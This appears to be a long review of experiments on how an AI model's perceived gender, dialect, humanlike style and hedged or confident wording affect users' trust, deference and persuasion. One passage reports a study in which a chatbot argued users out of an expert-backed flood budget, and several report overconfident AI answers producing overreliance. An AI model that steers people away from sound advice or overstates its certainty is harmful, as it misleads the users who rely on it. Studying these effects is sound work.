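According to the abstract, both groups relied more on the standard version, but for the queer slang speakers the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The only sizeable effect is the African American English speakers' preference for standard English. The figures also exclude the roughly one-fifth of each group who didn't notice that the agent was using their variety.

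The researchers had predicted the reverse. In their comments, some participants did judge the agent's status by its dialect. One African American English speaker wrote that the standard agent "sounds like an intelligent being", while the other agent didn't seem to know "how to speak proper English". People can evidently hold a low opinion of a dialect they speak themselves. But the researchers tagged only 1.6% of this group's comments as calling the language improper. Far more participants said that the standard version was easy to understand (15.6%) or commented on its formality (11.6%).

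Others objected because the speaker was a machine. One participant didn't want to hear the dialect from a machine, "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black." Another thought it sounded like a joke. Such people may think highly of African American English and resent a machine's imitation of it for that reason. Basoah and colleagues favour this explanation, arguing that a speaker earns the right to a dialect by belonging to the group, which a language model can't do.

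Another possible explanation is that the imitation was poor. GPT-4 translated the phrases, and African American English varies across the country, so even a phrase that four judges accepted could have sounded wrong to someone from another city. The questions themselves were in standard English, which didn't help. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show that African American English speakers look down on their own dialect.

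Queer slang speakers were more amused. The researchers tagged 32% of this group's comments as expressing positive emotions about the slang version, and one participant wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!" Others found it exaggerated or mocking, and said that nobody talks like that all the time. Basoah and colleagues suggest that the groups differed because many people grow up speaking African American English with their families, while most pick up queer slang later in life. Another possible reason is that teachers are less likely to have corrected someone for saying "diva" on the grounds that it is bad grammar.

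Chaves and colleagues describe an experiment by Elsholz and colleagues in which users found a chatbot that spoke Shakespearean English more fun, but one that spoke modern English easier to use. Neither style demeaned anyone, so some of the preference for standard English may be a preference for wording that is easiest to read.

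## How perceived identity changes trust

Trust is the belief that a speaker is competent, honest or well-meaning. People often hold one of these beliefs without the others. They may think a neighbour means well but doubt his tax advice, or believe that an assistant knows a lot of medicine but suspect it of telling them what they want to hear.

Stereotypes about a group can raise trust in an assistant's intentions and lower trust in its ability, or the reverse. Many people think of women as warmer than men, and of men as more competent, at least at jobs they associate with men. Users could therefore trust an assistant's intentions more, and its ability less, if it seems female. If a researcher asked only "How much do you trust this assistant?", the two effects could cancel out in the answers.

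### Stereotype fit

The main prediction in this field is that trust depends on stereotype fit, the match between a speaker's perceived group and the task or position that stereotypes assign to that group. It draws on role congruity theory, which the psychologists Alice Eagly and Steven Karau proposed in 2002 to explain prejudice against female leaders. According to the theory, people have beliefs about what women are like, such as caring, and what leaders need to be, such as assertive. When these beliefs don't match, people judge a woman less suited to leading. If she leads anyway and is assertive, they may also dislike her for not behaving as they think a woman should.

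The theory suggests that people will trust a feminine assistant more with feminine tasks and a masculine one more with masculine tasks. In *How Can I Help You?* (Pinelli, Sarda and Bry, 2023), participants thought a conversational agent with no gender should be more masculine in stereotypically male situations and more feminine in stereotypically female ones. But someone who expects a male voice at a garage can still trust a female one after hearing it talk about brakes.

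Evidence on trust itself was mixed before 2026. The 1997 tutoring experiment found stereotype fit for computers with recorded voices, but Jones and Zellou's larger version with synthetic voices didn't. In *Gender and Task Alignment Influences the Credibility of Feminine but Not Masculine AI*, Videira and DeAndrea (2026) had participants judge the credibility (competence, trustworthiness and goodwill) of assistants that appeared female or male and did a stereotypically feminine or masculine task.

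Participants found assistants they perceived as very feminine the most credible of all on feminine tasks and the least credible on masculine ones. The type of task didn't affect the credibility of assistants they perceived as masculine. Participants didn't prefer female assistants overall.

Only half of the predicted pattern appeared. If credibility depended only on how well the assistant's gender fit the task, a masculine assistant would have lost credibility on feminine tasks, but it didn't. Perhaps people treat male speakers as the default, as they do when guessing an unnamed character's gender, and so don't find them out of place on any task. The stereotype that men are competent may also extend to tasks people associate with women.

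The result depends on how feminine participants perceived an assistant to be, which experimenters can't assign at random as they can its appearance. Participants who found an assistant unconvincing about a masculine subject might have come to see it as more feminine for that reason. The result also concerns very feminine assistants, and text alone may rarely create such a strong impression of femininity. Even the most feminine of Fadaei and colleagues' instructions produced only a mild impression on average.

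### A game with labelled partners

Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, didn't ask people how much they trusted anyone. They had 402 people in the UK play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game in economics in which misplaced trust is costly. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate ("go team") or defect ("go solo"). The payoffs appear in a 2024 preprint of the study:

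| | Partner goes team | Partner goes solo |
|---|---|---|
| **You go team** | 70 points each | You get 0, your partner 100 |
| **You go solo** | You get 100, your partner 0 | 30 points each |

Going solo earns you 30 points more whatever your partner does (100 instead of 70, or 30 instead of 0). But if both players reason this way, each gets 30 points when they could have had 70.

Each participant played ten rounds, always with a new partner, so nobody could build a reputation or take revenge. An icon and a line of text labeled each partner as a human or an AI bot, and as male, female, non-binary or without a gender identity. The partners' moves were random, so the labels were the only information participants had about them.

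Participants also predicted each partner's choice. This matters because people go solo for different reasons. A player who expects the partner to cooperate and goes solo anyway is exploiting the partner. A player who expects the partner to go solo may only be avoiding a loss, and Bazazi and colleagues mostly interpret this as distrust. (A selfish player who thinks everyone else is selfish too would do the same.)

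Participants cooperated most with partners labelled female and least with partners labelled male. When they went solo against a female-labelled partner, 49% of the time they were exploiting her, compared with 18% for male-labelled partners. It looks as if people regarded women as easy prey. But players can only exploit a partner they expect to cooperate, and they expected that of women far more often. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the percentages in the paper, with human and AI partners combined:

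| Partner's label | Participants cooperated | Participants expected cooperation | Exploited the partner when they expected cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 59% | 73% | 28% |
| Non-binary | 50% | 66% | 34% |
| No gender identity | 49% | 61% | 31% |
| Male | 40% | 40% | 28% |

Labelling the partner female made participants more likely to expect cooperation, which gave them more opportunities to exploit it. When they did expect cooperation, they exploited it equally often whether the partner was labelled female or male, so the female label doesn't seem to have made them more willing to exploit someone they trusted.

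The male label changed expectations more than the female one. Participants expected cooperation from 61% of the partners without a gender identity, and the male label lowered that figure by 21 points while the female label raised it by 12. Participants didn't extend their distrust of men to the partners without a gender identity, although the male default might have suggested that they would. But those partners were explicitly labelled as having no gender, whereas an ordinary assistant doesn't mention one.

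The distrust of men was only partly justified. Women in the experiment cooperated in about 52% of rounds and men in about 45%, but a difference of 7 points doesn't justify a gap of 33 points in what participants expected. For the AI partners the distrust had no basis, since labeling a bot female doesn't make it more cooperative. In *Social overshadowing* (2023), which reports three experiments, people were also more likely to cooperate with female partners than male ones, but only by 4 to 5 points.

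### Whether people treat a labelled AI like a labelled human

Participants cooperated with 48% of the AI partners and 51% of the human ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their reasons for not cooperating differed more. When they didn't cooperate, they were trying to exploit their partner 41% of the time with an AI and 30% of the time with a human. Most people presumably feel less guilty about exploiting an AI than a person.

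Exploitation was most common against AI partners labelled female. Participants cooperated with 55% of these and with 62% of women. Female was the only gender label for which the human and AI rates differed significantly (p = 0.038). However, Bazazi and colleagues made four such comparisons, and at least one result this strong would turn up by chance about one time in seven. A test across all the labels found no significant difference in cooperation (p = 0.49).

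The findings for male-labelled AI are less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, participants distrusted it more than they distrusted men, but in the detailed results, human men were the partners participants most often expected to go solo. A more cautious summary from Karpus's university, LMU's *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI* (2025), describes the distrust as comparable. That fits the cooperation rates of 40% for male-labelled AI and 39% for men.

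Both men and women favoured female-labelled partners, women more strongly than men. Women cooperated with 69% of the human women and 38% of the human men, a gap of 31 points. With AI partners, the gap was 17 points (61% for female-labelled AI and 44% for male-labelled AI), so the AI label may have weakened the stereotype among women without removing it. Among men, the gap was 14 points with human partners and 12 with AI.

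The game tests whether people think a partner means well. The partner's competence hardly matters, because cooperating takes almost no skill. The female label's advantage here is therefore compatible with Videira and DeAndrea's finding that very feminine assistants did worst on masculine tasks.

People also had unusually little to judge by. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026), participants exchanged messages with their partners before each choice and knew when a partner was an AI. They cooperated as often with fair AI agents as with humans, but less often with agents that were selfish or cooperated almost unconditionally. If conduct has this much influence, a gender label probably matters less to someone who has had a few exchanges with an assistant than to someone who has seen only its icon.

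### Johan and Johanna

In October 2026, researchers including Mary Hausfeld of the University of Limerick reported an experiment in which 189 participants did office tasks in virtual reality with an AI assistant (Landymore, 2026, *There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents*). The assistant was an ordinary chatbot, a faceless desktop robot, or a humanlike figure sitting next to them. Participants then split real money between themselves and the assistant.

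Loupia (2026) reports in *Une IA présentée comme une femme reçoit 10 % d'argent en moins* that 93 people worked with a male assistant called Johan and 96 with a female one called Johanna, both running on the same language model. The pot was 4 Swiss francs, and Johanna got 42 centimes less than Johan on average.

The gap of about 10% given in news reports must be a share of the pot, not of Johan's pay. Landymore gives the exact figure as 10.25%. If 42 centimes were 10.25% of Johan's pay, he would have received about 4.10 francs from a pot of 4 francs. Relative to his pay, the gap was therefore larger. If he got half the pot, for example, Johanna received 21% less than he did.

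Euronews' *Female AI agents would get paid 10% less than male ones* (2026) presents the result as evidence that people trust male agents more, as well as pay them more. But payment isn't a direct measure of trust, since a person might pay an assistant generously for a report and still check every figure in it. An assistant can't spend money, so a participant who gave it some was probably acknowledging its contribution or trying to be fair.

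The pay gap may also have had more to do with how human Johanna seemed than with her apparent ability. Participants trusted the humanlike figures more than the chatbot and the robot, and gave them more money and more credit for the work. They also found Johanna less humanlike than Johan. If people pay more to figures that seem more human, that could account for some of the pay gap. Why Johanna seemed less human would still need explaining, because Bazazi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Borau and colleagues in which female bots generally seemed more human than male ones.

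Johanna may have been a less convincing figure than Johan. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Humanlike AI* describes agents with these names in an earlier virtual-office study as having distinctive faces, humanlike bodies and human clothes. Any two such figures differ in more than gender, so an experimenter who uses one man and one woman can't tell whether people underpay women or only that woman. Testing several male and several female agents would distinguish the two explanations.

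In interviews, participants denied that the humanlike assistants had influenced them. The students in the 1997 tutoring experiment also denied stereotyping the computers. People who believe they judge an assistant by its work may be wrong, so their survey answers are weak evidence of whether gender affects their trust.

### From labels to style

All these studies made gender obvious. Bazazi and colleagues stated it in words, the Limerick researchers conveyed it through a body, and Videira and DeAndrea's assistants appeared female or male. *Hi. I'm Molly, Your Virtual Interviewer!* (2024) describes the logic of this approach. The researchers gave an AI interviewer avatars of different genders and races but kept its dialogue, accent, nods and smiles the same. Because its style did not vary, they could isolate the effect of a visible identity.

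Ordinary assistants present the opposite case, in which users see the style and have to infer the identity. Can the results be carried over? A rough calculation helps. AI partners labelled female got 14.7 percentage points more cooperation than those labelled male. Suppose that a label puts a partner at one end of Fadaei and colleagues' scale of masculinity and femininity, and that cooperation changes evenly along it. Their most masculine and most feminine chats were 2.51 points apart on average, on a scale 6 points long. The expected difference in cooperation would then be:

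14.7 × 2.51 / 6 ≈ 6 percentage points

The chats with neutral instructions leaned 0.27 points towards masculine, so by the same reasoning the loss would be less than one percentage point compared with a perfectly neutral partner.

These figures are not forecasts. If trust falls only when an assistant seems very feminine, as Videira and DeAndrea's results may suggest, a mild impression might have no effect. A label could also correspond to an impression short of the end of the scale, in which case each step along the scale would have a larger effect. But the calculation shows why a large effect from labels needn't mean a large effect from text.

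A label affects a player's trust in a partner only through stereotypes, whereas style also affects trust directly. Users may trust a hedged answer less because it sounds less certain, or a warm one more because it sounds kind, without thinking of a woman. If a researcher varies only the wording and trust changes, the cause could be the wording itself, the gender that users inferred, or both. The same question arises for Duan and colleagues' experiments on wording.

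To separate the effect of an assistant's style from the effect of its perceived gender, an experimenter has to vary them independently. For instance, four groups of users could each get a different combination of warm or brisk answers and a male or female name. If briskness reduced trust in the female-named assistant more than in the male-named one, then users must be judging the same style differently depending on gender. If it reduced trust in both equally, the wording would be enough to explain the loss.

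### Friendly and direct directions to an embassy

In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's style without giving it a gender. They asked 470 Americans to imagine arriving in a foreign capital without their phone or documents and to find their embassy on a map. About a third got help from a friendly version of the chatbot, called NAVI, about a third from a direct version, and the rest followed written instructions. Both versions had a robot icon and described the same route.

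| | Friendly NAVI | Direct NAVI |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the conversation (19 to 133) | 101.9 | 95.9 |
| Found the embassy | 76% | 62% |

The difference in satisfaction was 0.36 standard deviations, which is small to moderate. But participants didn't rate the friendly version as significantly more helpful, or more natural and humanlike. They never learned whether they had picked the right building, so they may not have realised that the friendly version was the better guide. People who followed written instructions did best.

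The friendly version's advantage probably came partly from the extra help it gave, not just its tone. It repeated instructions when people seemed confused and sometimes mentioned a nearby landmark. A brusque version that repeated the directions might have done just as well.

The two versions of NAVI resemble the warm and terse styles that Fadaei and colleagues' participants perceived as feminine and masculine. Users were more satisfied with the friendly version. If they had thought of it as a woman and judged it by stereotype fit, they should have had less confidence in its directions, because navigation is stereotypically a male task. The result doesn't refute stereotype fit, because Derner and colleagues didn't ask about trust or NAVI's gender, and people can enjoy talking to a guide they don't believe. But it does suggest that any penalty for sounding feminine was too small to outweigh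 the appeal of friendliness.

### Humanlike style in six countries

Much of the worry about humanlike assistants is that people will trust them too much. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two studies with 3,500 people in ten countries. In the second study, 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States each had a conversation of about four minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o on an everyday topic such as food. All of them knew it was an AI.

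The researchers made the chatbot more humanlike in two ways, separately and together. One change gave it a human name, a human emoji instead of a robot one, an informal tone, and replies that varied in speed and length. The other made it sociable, with warmth, empathy and follow-up questions. Participants then played a trust game and decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI. In the usual version of this game, the entrusted points increase and the partner decides how many to return, so a player who expects to be cheated should entrust very few.

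With both changes, participants rated the chatbot about 0.4 points more humanlike on a five-point scale than the version with neither. They also sent it more messages (d = 0.25), but they entrusted almost exactly the same number of points to it (d = 0.002). The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference in points entrusted of 0.2 standard deviations or more.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because participants didn't think the humanlike version was any more competent or intelligent. That explanation would also fit the courtroom experiment, where style changed both apparent competence and trust. But it doesn't explain why people in the virtual office trusted the humanlike figures more than a chatbot, which may be because a body at the next desk is a much stronger cue than an emoji and a chatty tone.

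Some countries differed from the average. In Brazil, humanlike design increased reported trust. In Japan, people reported less trust when the chatbot had the humanlike presentation without the added warmth. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues wonder whether Japanese users are quicker to notice when a humanlike machine seems inauthentic because they are familiar with such machines.

These country results need a lot of caution, as the researchers say. Each version had only about 100 participants per country. The researchers compared three humanlike versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. If humanlike design had no effect anywhere, about five would still be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The contrast between Brazil and Japan justifies a larger study in both countries, but not yet designing different assistants for each.

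If the Japanese result holds up, the informal tone may be part of the reason. The researchers wrote the chatbot's instructions in English and left the choice of informal wording in each language to the chatbot. In English, an informal tone mostly means contractions and slang. In Japanese, dropping the polite verb endings also implies that the speaker is close to the listener or has a higher rank, and the speaker's choice of word for "I" can suggest an age and a gender. The same instructions may therefore have given Americans a relaxed chatbot called Alex and Japanese participants an overfamiliar stranger. The experiment can't test this, because the tone changed together with the name, the emoji and the timing, and the researchers didn't ask participants whom they had pictured.

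## How perceived identity changes deference to advice and instructions

Deference means acting on a speaker's advice or instruction in place of one's own judgement. Trust is one reason to defer, but people also defer because they are in a hurry or have nothing else to go on. A driver on holiday may suspect that her navigation app is wrong but still turn left because there is a lorry behind her and she has no better idea. Driving home, she may like the app's voice but ignore its directions because she knows a better route. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice. Most research on AI uses "reliance" for what this section calls deference.

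### Measures of deference

The simplest measure of deference is agreement, or how often people's final answers match the system's. Some people would have given the same answer anyway, so researchers compare this rate with the rate among people who never saw the system's answer.

Researchers can also ask people for an answer before they see the advice, then count how many switch. If the answers are numbers, they can calculate the weight of advice:

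weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose you think a cactus needs water every 20 days, an assistant says 40, and you settle on 28. You moved 8 of a possible 20 days toward its answer, so the weight you gave the advice is 0.4. The weight would be 0 if you had ignored the advice and 1 if you had adopted it.

These measures don't show whether people were right to defer. For that, researchers need questions with known answers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) names the four possible outcomes:

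| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The user follows it** | Correct adherence | Detrimental adherence |
| **The user overrides it** | Detrimental override | Corrective override |

A useful hedge would reduce detrimental adherence, which many researchers call overreliance, without reducing correct adherence.

AI advice can also affect whether people answer at all. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 314 people faced six hard questions about films and could leave any of them unanswered. Those who could consult an AI tool left questions unanswered far less often. The same happened with another 310 people, although this time all the AI's answers were wrong. An experiment that requires people to answer every question would miss this effect.

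### Hedged answers to medical questions

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedging makes people defer less. The researchers gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions that few laypeople could answer. Three of the four groups saw answers from a fictional search engine called "AI system A", which the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Everyone could also search the web.

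One group saw only plain answers. In the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but..."). The system answered half of the questions correctly, and the hedges were placed at random among right and wrong answers.

| What the group saw | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly | Belief that it was trustworthy (1–5) | Willingness to use it (1–5) |
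|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.90 | 3.25 |
| Some first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.86 | 2.91 |
| Some impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 4.00 | 3.36 |
| No system | 58.4% | 74.2% | | |

First-person hedges made people agree with the system less often and answer correctly more often. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. Neither kind changed people's trust in the system's ability, honesty and goodwill. Neither made the system seem more human, an effect that Abercrombie and colleagues consider a drawback of hedges.

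Random hedges made people more accurate even though they gave no clue to which answers were wrong, probably because they prompted people to check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the plain ones. Checking exposes wrong answers and mostly confirms right ones. When the system was wrong, a first-person hedge raised people's accuracy from 44% to 52%, and when it was right, a hedge lowered it only from 92% to 89%.

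Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges have a stronger effect than impersonal ones, but the evidence for this is mixed. Agreement did not differ significantly between the group shown first-person hedges and the group shown impersonal ones. Within the impersonal group, agreement fell from 85% for plain answers to 71% for hedged ones, a larger drop than in the first-person group, where it fell from 80% to 73%.

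First-person hedges seem to reflect worse on the speaker than impersonal ones such as "It's not clear." They made people less willing to use the system. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group blamed the system's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed the question or the sources.

### Confident and hedged wording in later experiments

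When people have nothing else to judge an answer by, the exact phrase that introduces it can greatly affect whether they rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% on "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% on "I am certain it's".

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, compared such phrases in four languages. They recruited 45 people who spoke English and French, 45 who spoke English and German, and 45 who spoke English and Japanese. Each person saw a hard geography question and the first few words of an AI's answer, then chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Participants relied on confident openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

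To estimate how often this would mislead people, the researchers multiplied these rates by how often a model is wrong when it sounds certain. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model, that was 11.3% of the time in English and 14.9% in Japanese:

English: 0.663 × 0.113 ≈ 7.5%

Japanese: 0.789 × 0.149 ≈ 11.7%

The calculation assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones, which is reasonable here because they never saw the answers.

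GPT-4o also hedged more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers do. The extra hedging didn't protect the bilingual participants from overreliance, because they were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. They may have treated Japanese hedges as convention. But they also relied more on confident phrases in Japanese, so the difference may not be specific to hedges.

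Confident wording can also discourage people from looking for mistakes. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one AI explanation of why the behaviour in a picture was or wasn't morally acceptable. Most of the explanations contained a planted error, and their tone was hedged ("might", "perhaps"), neutral or confident ("definitely"). People reported an error in 50% of the hedged explanations, 47% of the neutral ones and 41% of the confident ones. Tone did not significantly affect how much they agreed with the AI's verdict or trusted it.

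These percentages seem to include explanations that had no error. On average, people reported errors in 58% of the flawed explanations, a higher rate than for any of the three tones. Part of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms. But the effect was strongest for explanations that left out a necessary step, so confident wording probably led people to miss some real errors.

Hedges help most when they appear on wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI has to pick it out from 24 similar ones. The person can't see which piece the AI has placed. The researchers asked 210 people to take that person's position and judge the AI's moves from its messages.

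With the AI's original messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong moves and couldn't tell them from right ones. The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message, and a hedge to the messages about wrong moves. With the revised messages, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the right ones. The description accounts for some of this improvement.

A real assistant could not place its hedges this well, because it would have to identify which of its moves were wrong. Poelitz and colleagues also tried hedging the moves where the model's uncertainty was highest. That uncertainty predicted errors only slightly better than chance, and people heeded these hedges without making better decisions. Models also rarely express doubt unprompted. In the same game, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification after 3.5% of instructions and GPT-5 after 16.7%.

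### Uncertainty or low status

People follow hedged advice less, and there are two possible explanations because a hedge can express doubt, politeness or low rank. They may be responding correctly to the uncertainty the assistant has stated. Or they may be giving less weight to a speaker who sounds low in status, as the students in the 1978 courtroom experiment perhaps did.

Both explanations are plausible because hedges convey both a speaker's uncertainty and their relative status. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024) cites experiments in which people answering trivia questions expressed more doubt when they felt they didn't know the answer, and listeners interpreted their hedges accurately. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes research showing that people also hedge more with listeners of higher status. A listener therefore has some reason to take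 a hedge as a sign of low rank, but rank is a poor guide to whether advice, such as a diagnosis of root rot in a plant, is correct.

To separate the explanations, an experimenter would have to vary the stated probability and the social style independently. Here are four invented answers that do this:

| Style | 90% likely | 60% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Assured | "There's a 90% chance that this is root rot. Repot it today." | "There's a 60% chance that this is root rot. Repot it today." |
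| Deferential | "Sorry to trouble you. There's a 90% chance that this is root rot. Would you mind repotting it today?" | "Sorry to trouble you. There's a 60% chance that this is root rot. Would you mind repotting it today?" |

Let D(p, s) be the share of users who repot the plant when the assistant states probability p in style s. Most experiments on hedging compare a confident answer with a hesitant one, which changes both at once. The difference they measure is a sum:

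D(90%, assured) − D(60%, deferential)
= [D(90%, assured) − D(60%, assured)] + [D(60%, assured) − D(60%, deferential)]

The first bracket is the effect of the probability and the second is the effect of the style. Measuring each effect separately requires all four answers, not only the two extreme ones. The second bracket will be zero if users respond only to uncertainty, and the first will be zero if they respond only to status.

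The experimenter should also ask users how likely they think root rot is. An apology might make "90%" sound like a polite exaggeration, and style would then affect deference by changing what users believe about the plant. The assistant should be right as often as it says it is, because otherwise the experimenter couldn't tell how much deference its answers deserve.

Nobody seems to have run this full design with an AI assistant yet, though such a study may exist. Some experiments cover part of it. Poelitz and colleagues kept the wording of the hedge the same and changed which moves it appeared on. Their results show that the benefit of a hedge depends on its accuracy, but they don't show why people heed it, because someone who simply looked down on hesitant speakers would also have rejected more of the hedged moves.

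In the experiment with African American English and queer slang, every suggestion contained a hedge and only the variety of English changed. African American English speakers accepted slightly more of the suggestions in standard English, so style can affect deference a little even when the stated uncertainty stays the same, though not necessarily because of status.

Kim and colleagues' results also suggest, indirectly, that people doubted the particular answer more than the speaker. If hedging made the system seem low in status, people should have deferred less to its plain answers too. But the two groups who saw hedges agreed with 80% and 85% of the plain answers, and the group who saw no hedges agreed with 81%. This suggests that uncertainty explains most of the drop in agreement, at least over eight questions. A user who reads "I'm not sure" every day for months might well come to think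 less of the assistant, and the fall in willingness to use the system hints at that.

The results from Japanese fit either explanation. If speakers of every rank hedge, a hedge is weak evidence of both doubt and low rank.

### AI managers presented as male or female

In the game where people exploited AI partners labelled female, the partners were the players' equals. A manager has power over people, so its gender might matter differently. In *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2025) put 556 Americans into teams of three to work out which of five cartoon suspects was a robber. They presented each team's manager as human or AI, and as male, female or of unspecified gender. The manager appeared to choose the best player, who won an extra £0.50, but there was no manager and the software picked the winner at random.

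Participants rated the manager's trustworthiness, competence and fairness from 0 to 10, and how willing they would be to work with a similar manager. Winners raised their ratings, most of all for male managers, while losers lowered theirs, most of all for female AI managers. Ratings by men who lost differed significantly between managers on all four questions.

The groups were small. Two-thirds of the players lost, and there were six kinds of manager, so only about 30 losing men rated each kind. The researchers' main statistical model also compares every group with people who had won under a male human manager, so a significant fall for female AI managers combines the effect of losing with the effect of the manager's gender.

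A larger follow-up didn't find the penalty. Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026), in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, ran a similar game with 1,157 people and only AI managers. They described the manager in a sentence of text, using "she", "he" or "the manager". The manager's gender made no significant difference to any of six ratings, even among people who lost the game. The earlier experiment had shown a picture of the manager, which may be why the results differ.

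In a second experiment, 1,348 people saw the manager's face but no description. They rated managers whose faces they found feminine as more trustworthy and competent than those whose faces they found masculine, the reverse of the earlier bias. The effect explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The finding also relies on how feminine each participant found the face, which the researchers couldn't assign at random.

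The managers in these experiments only announced a winner, so participants had no instructions to follow or refuse. The experiments therefore measure how people judge an AI in authority. The closest measure of deference is willingness to work with a similar manager, but an employee can dislike a manager and still follow instructions.

### Apparent expertise and rank

Han and colleagues' text experiment also varied how capable the manager seemed. The capable manager solved problems well and defended ideas "against opposition", while the less capable one approached challenges "with caution" and tended to give in. These descriptions resemble a powerful and a powerless speaker, although they mix skill with assertiveness. People who had lost rated the capable manager higher on all six questions, including fairness and trust, while winners mostly rated the two the same. Apparent status seems to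 make bad news easier to accept, but the effects were small, explaining about 1–2% of the variation in losers' ratings.

A speaker's official standing may affect deference less than expected. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made forecasts and revised them after seeing advice. The weight of advice was nearly the same for a "personal AI" (0.41) and a human expert (0.44).

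In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in Britain whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a flood barrier in a fictional city. Participants then chatted with an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Of those who had first approved the budget, 54–60% rejected it after the chat, depending on the version of the assistant. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approval.

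This may overstate how readily people defer to an assistant over experts. The assistant's advice came last, and it ended its answers by encouraging people to re-evaluate the budget. No group reconsidered the budget without it. Some participants may also have found its arguments convincing, in which case they were using their own judgement.

The assistant's social style had no detectable effect on whether participants switched. About the same share switched with a warm version, which praised their questions and used emojis, as with a neutral version that made the same arguments.

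In this experiment, people who said they knew more about AI rated the assistant as less competent, yet they were more likely to switch to its side. Yazan and colleagues suggest that these people may have overrated their own ability to judge its advice, or used the advice strategically without thinking highly of the assistant.

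## How perceived identity changes persuasion

Persuasion is a change in someone's attitude or belief caused by what a speaker says. A driver who turns left when her navigation app tells her to, only because she has no better idea, has deferred to the app without being persuaded. Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking people for their opinion before and after they hear an argument.

Much of the research on identity and persuasion is about gender and politics. In *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*, Dolan (2026) reports that women seem to be less persuasive than men on average, though the evidence is mixed. Listeners may give women less credit because of stereotypes, such as the idea that men know more about defence. They may also be responding to differences in how men and women argue or sound. Dolan also mentions two experiments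 from 2015 in which voters tended to prefer candidates with lower-pitched voices.

### Why human speakers make this hard to study

Changing only a speaker's apparent gender is difficult because people adjust to each other as they talk. In *Perceived gender and political persuasion* (2023), Combs, Tierney and colleagues had 596 Democrats chat by text in early 2020 about which candidate was most likely to beat Donald Trump. Each participant saw a male or female avatar for their partner. In some mixed-gender pairs, one person's avatar showed the wrong gender without that person knowing.

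With accurate avatars, men influenced their partners more than women did. Showing a man as a woman reversed the gap, but showing a woman as a man did not increase her influence. These results can't be credited to the avatar alone, because the conversation changed too. The researchers scored participants' political vocabulary by how masculine or feminine it sounded, and women used the most masculine words when their partners took them for men. Presumably, those partners wrote to them as they would to a man, and the women replied in a similar style.

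The study also suggests that much of the gap came from the listeners. Men showed no significant sign of having changed their minds, except when their partner took them for women. Women were about equally open to male and female partners. Suppose that any speaker moves a woman by 6 points and a man by 2. In a mixed pair, the man will move his partner by 6 points and the woman will move hers by 2, so he will look three times as persuasive although they argue equally well. (The comparison with same-gender pairs is only suggestive, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign people's real gender.)

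In *Gender and policy persuasion*, Anderson-Nilsson and Clayton (2021) recorded scripted 90-second debates between two fictional candidates of the same party, Susan Miller and Brian Johnson. They randomly varied which candidate took which side, so the arguments stayed the same while the speaker's gender changed. Listeners then chose whom they agreed with. On whether to sell birth control pills without a prescription, Democrats were more likely to agree with Susan whichever side she took, and Republicans were more likely to agree with Brian. The researchers hadn't predicted this pattern, and the effect of gender differed from issue to issue.

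*Women, the intellectually humble, and liberals write more persuasive political arguments* tested written arguments with the writers' identities hidden, as Dolan describes. Readers found women's arguments more persuasive, so the way women argue is not a general handicap, at least in writing.

None of these methods keeps the argument constant in a live conversation, where the speaker has to respond to what the listener says. An AI caller comes much closer, because the same language model can follow the same instructions in every call while the software gives it a different voice.

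### Political phone calls from an AI

Ethan Busby and colleagues at Brigham Young University and Purdue University ran this experiment and published it in the journal *PNAS* in 2026. They recruited about 4,300 US adults in May and June 2025, aiming for a sample that resembled the adult population. Half discussed government spending on national defence, which people stereotypically associate with men, and half discussed aid to the poor, which people associate with women. The researchers balanced the groups by participants' gender and party.

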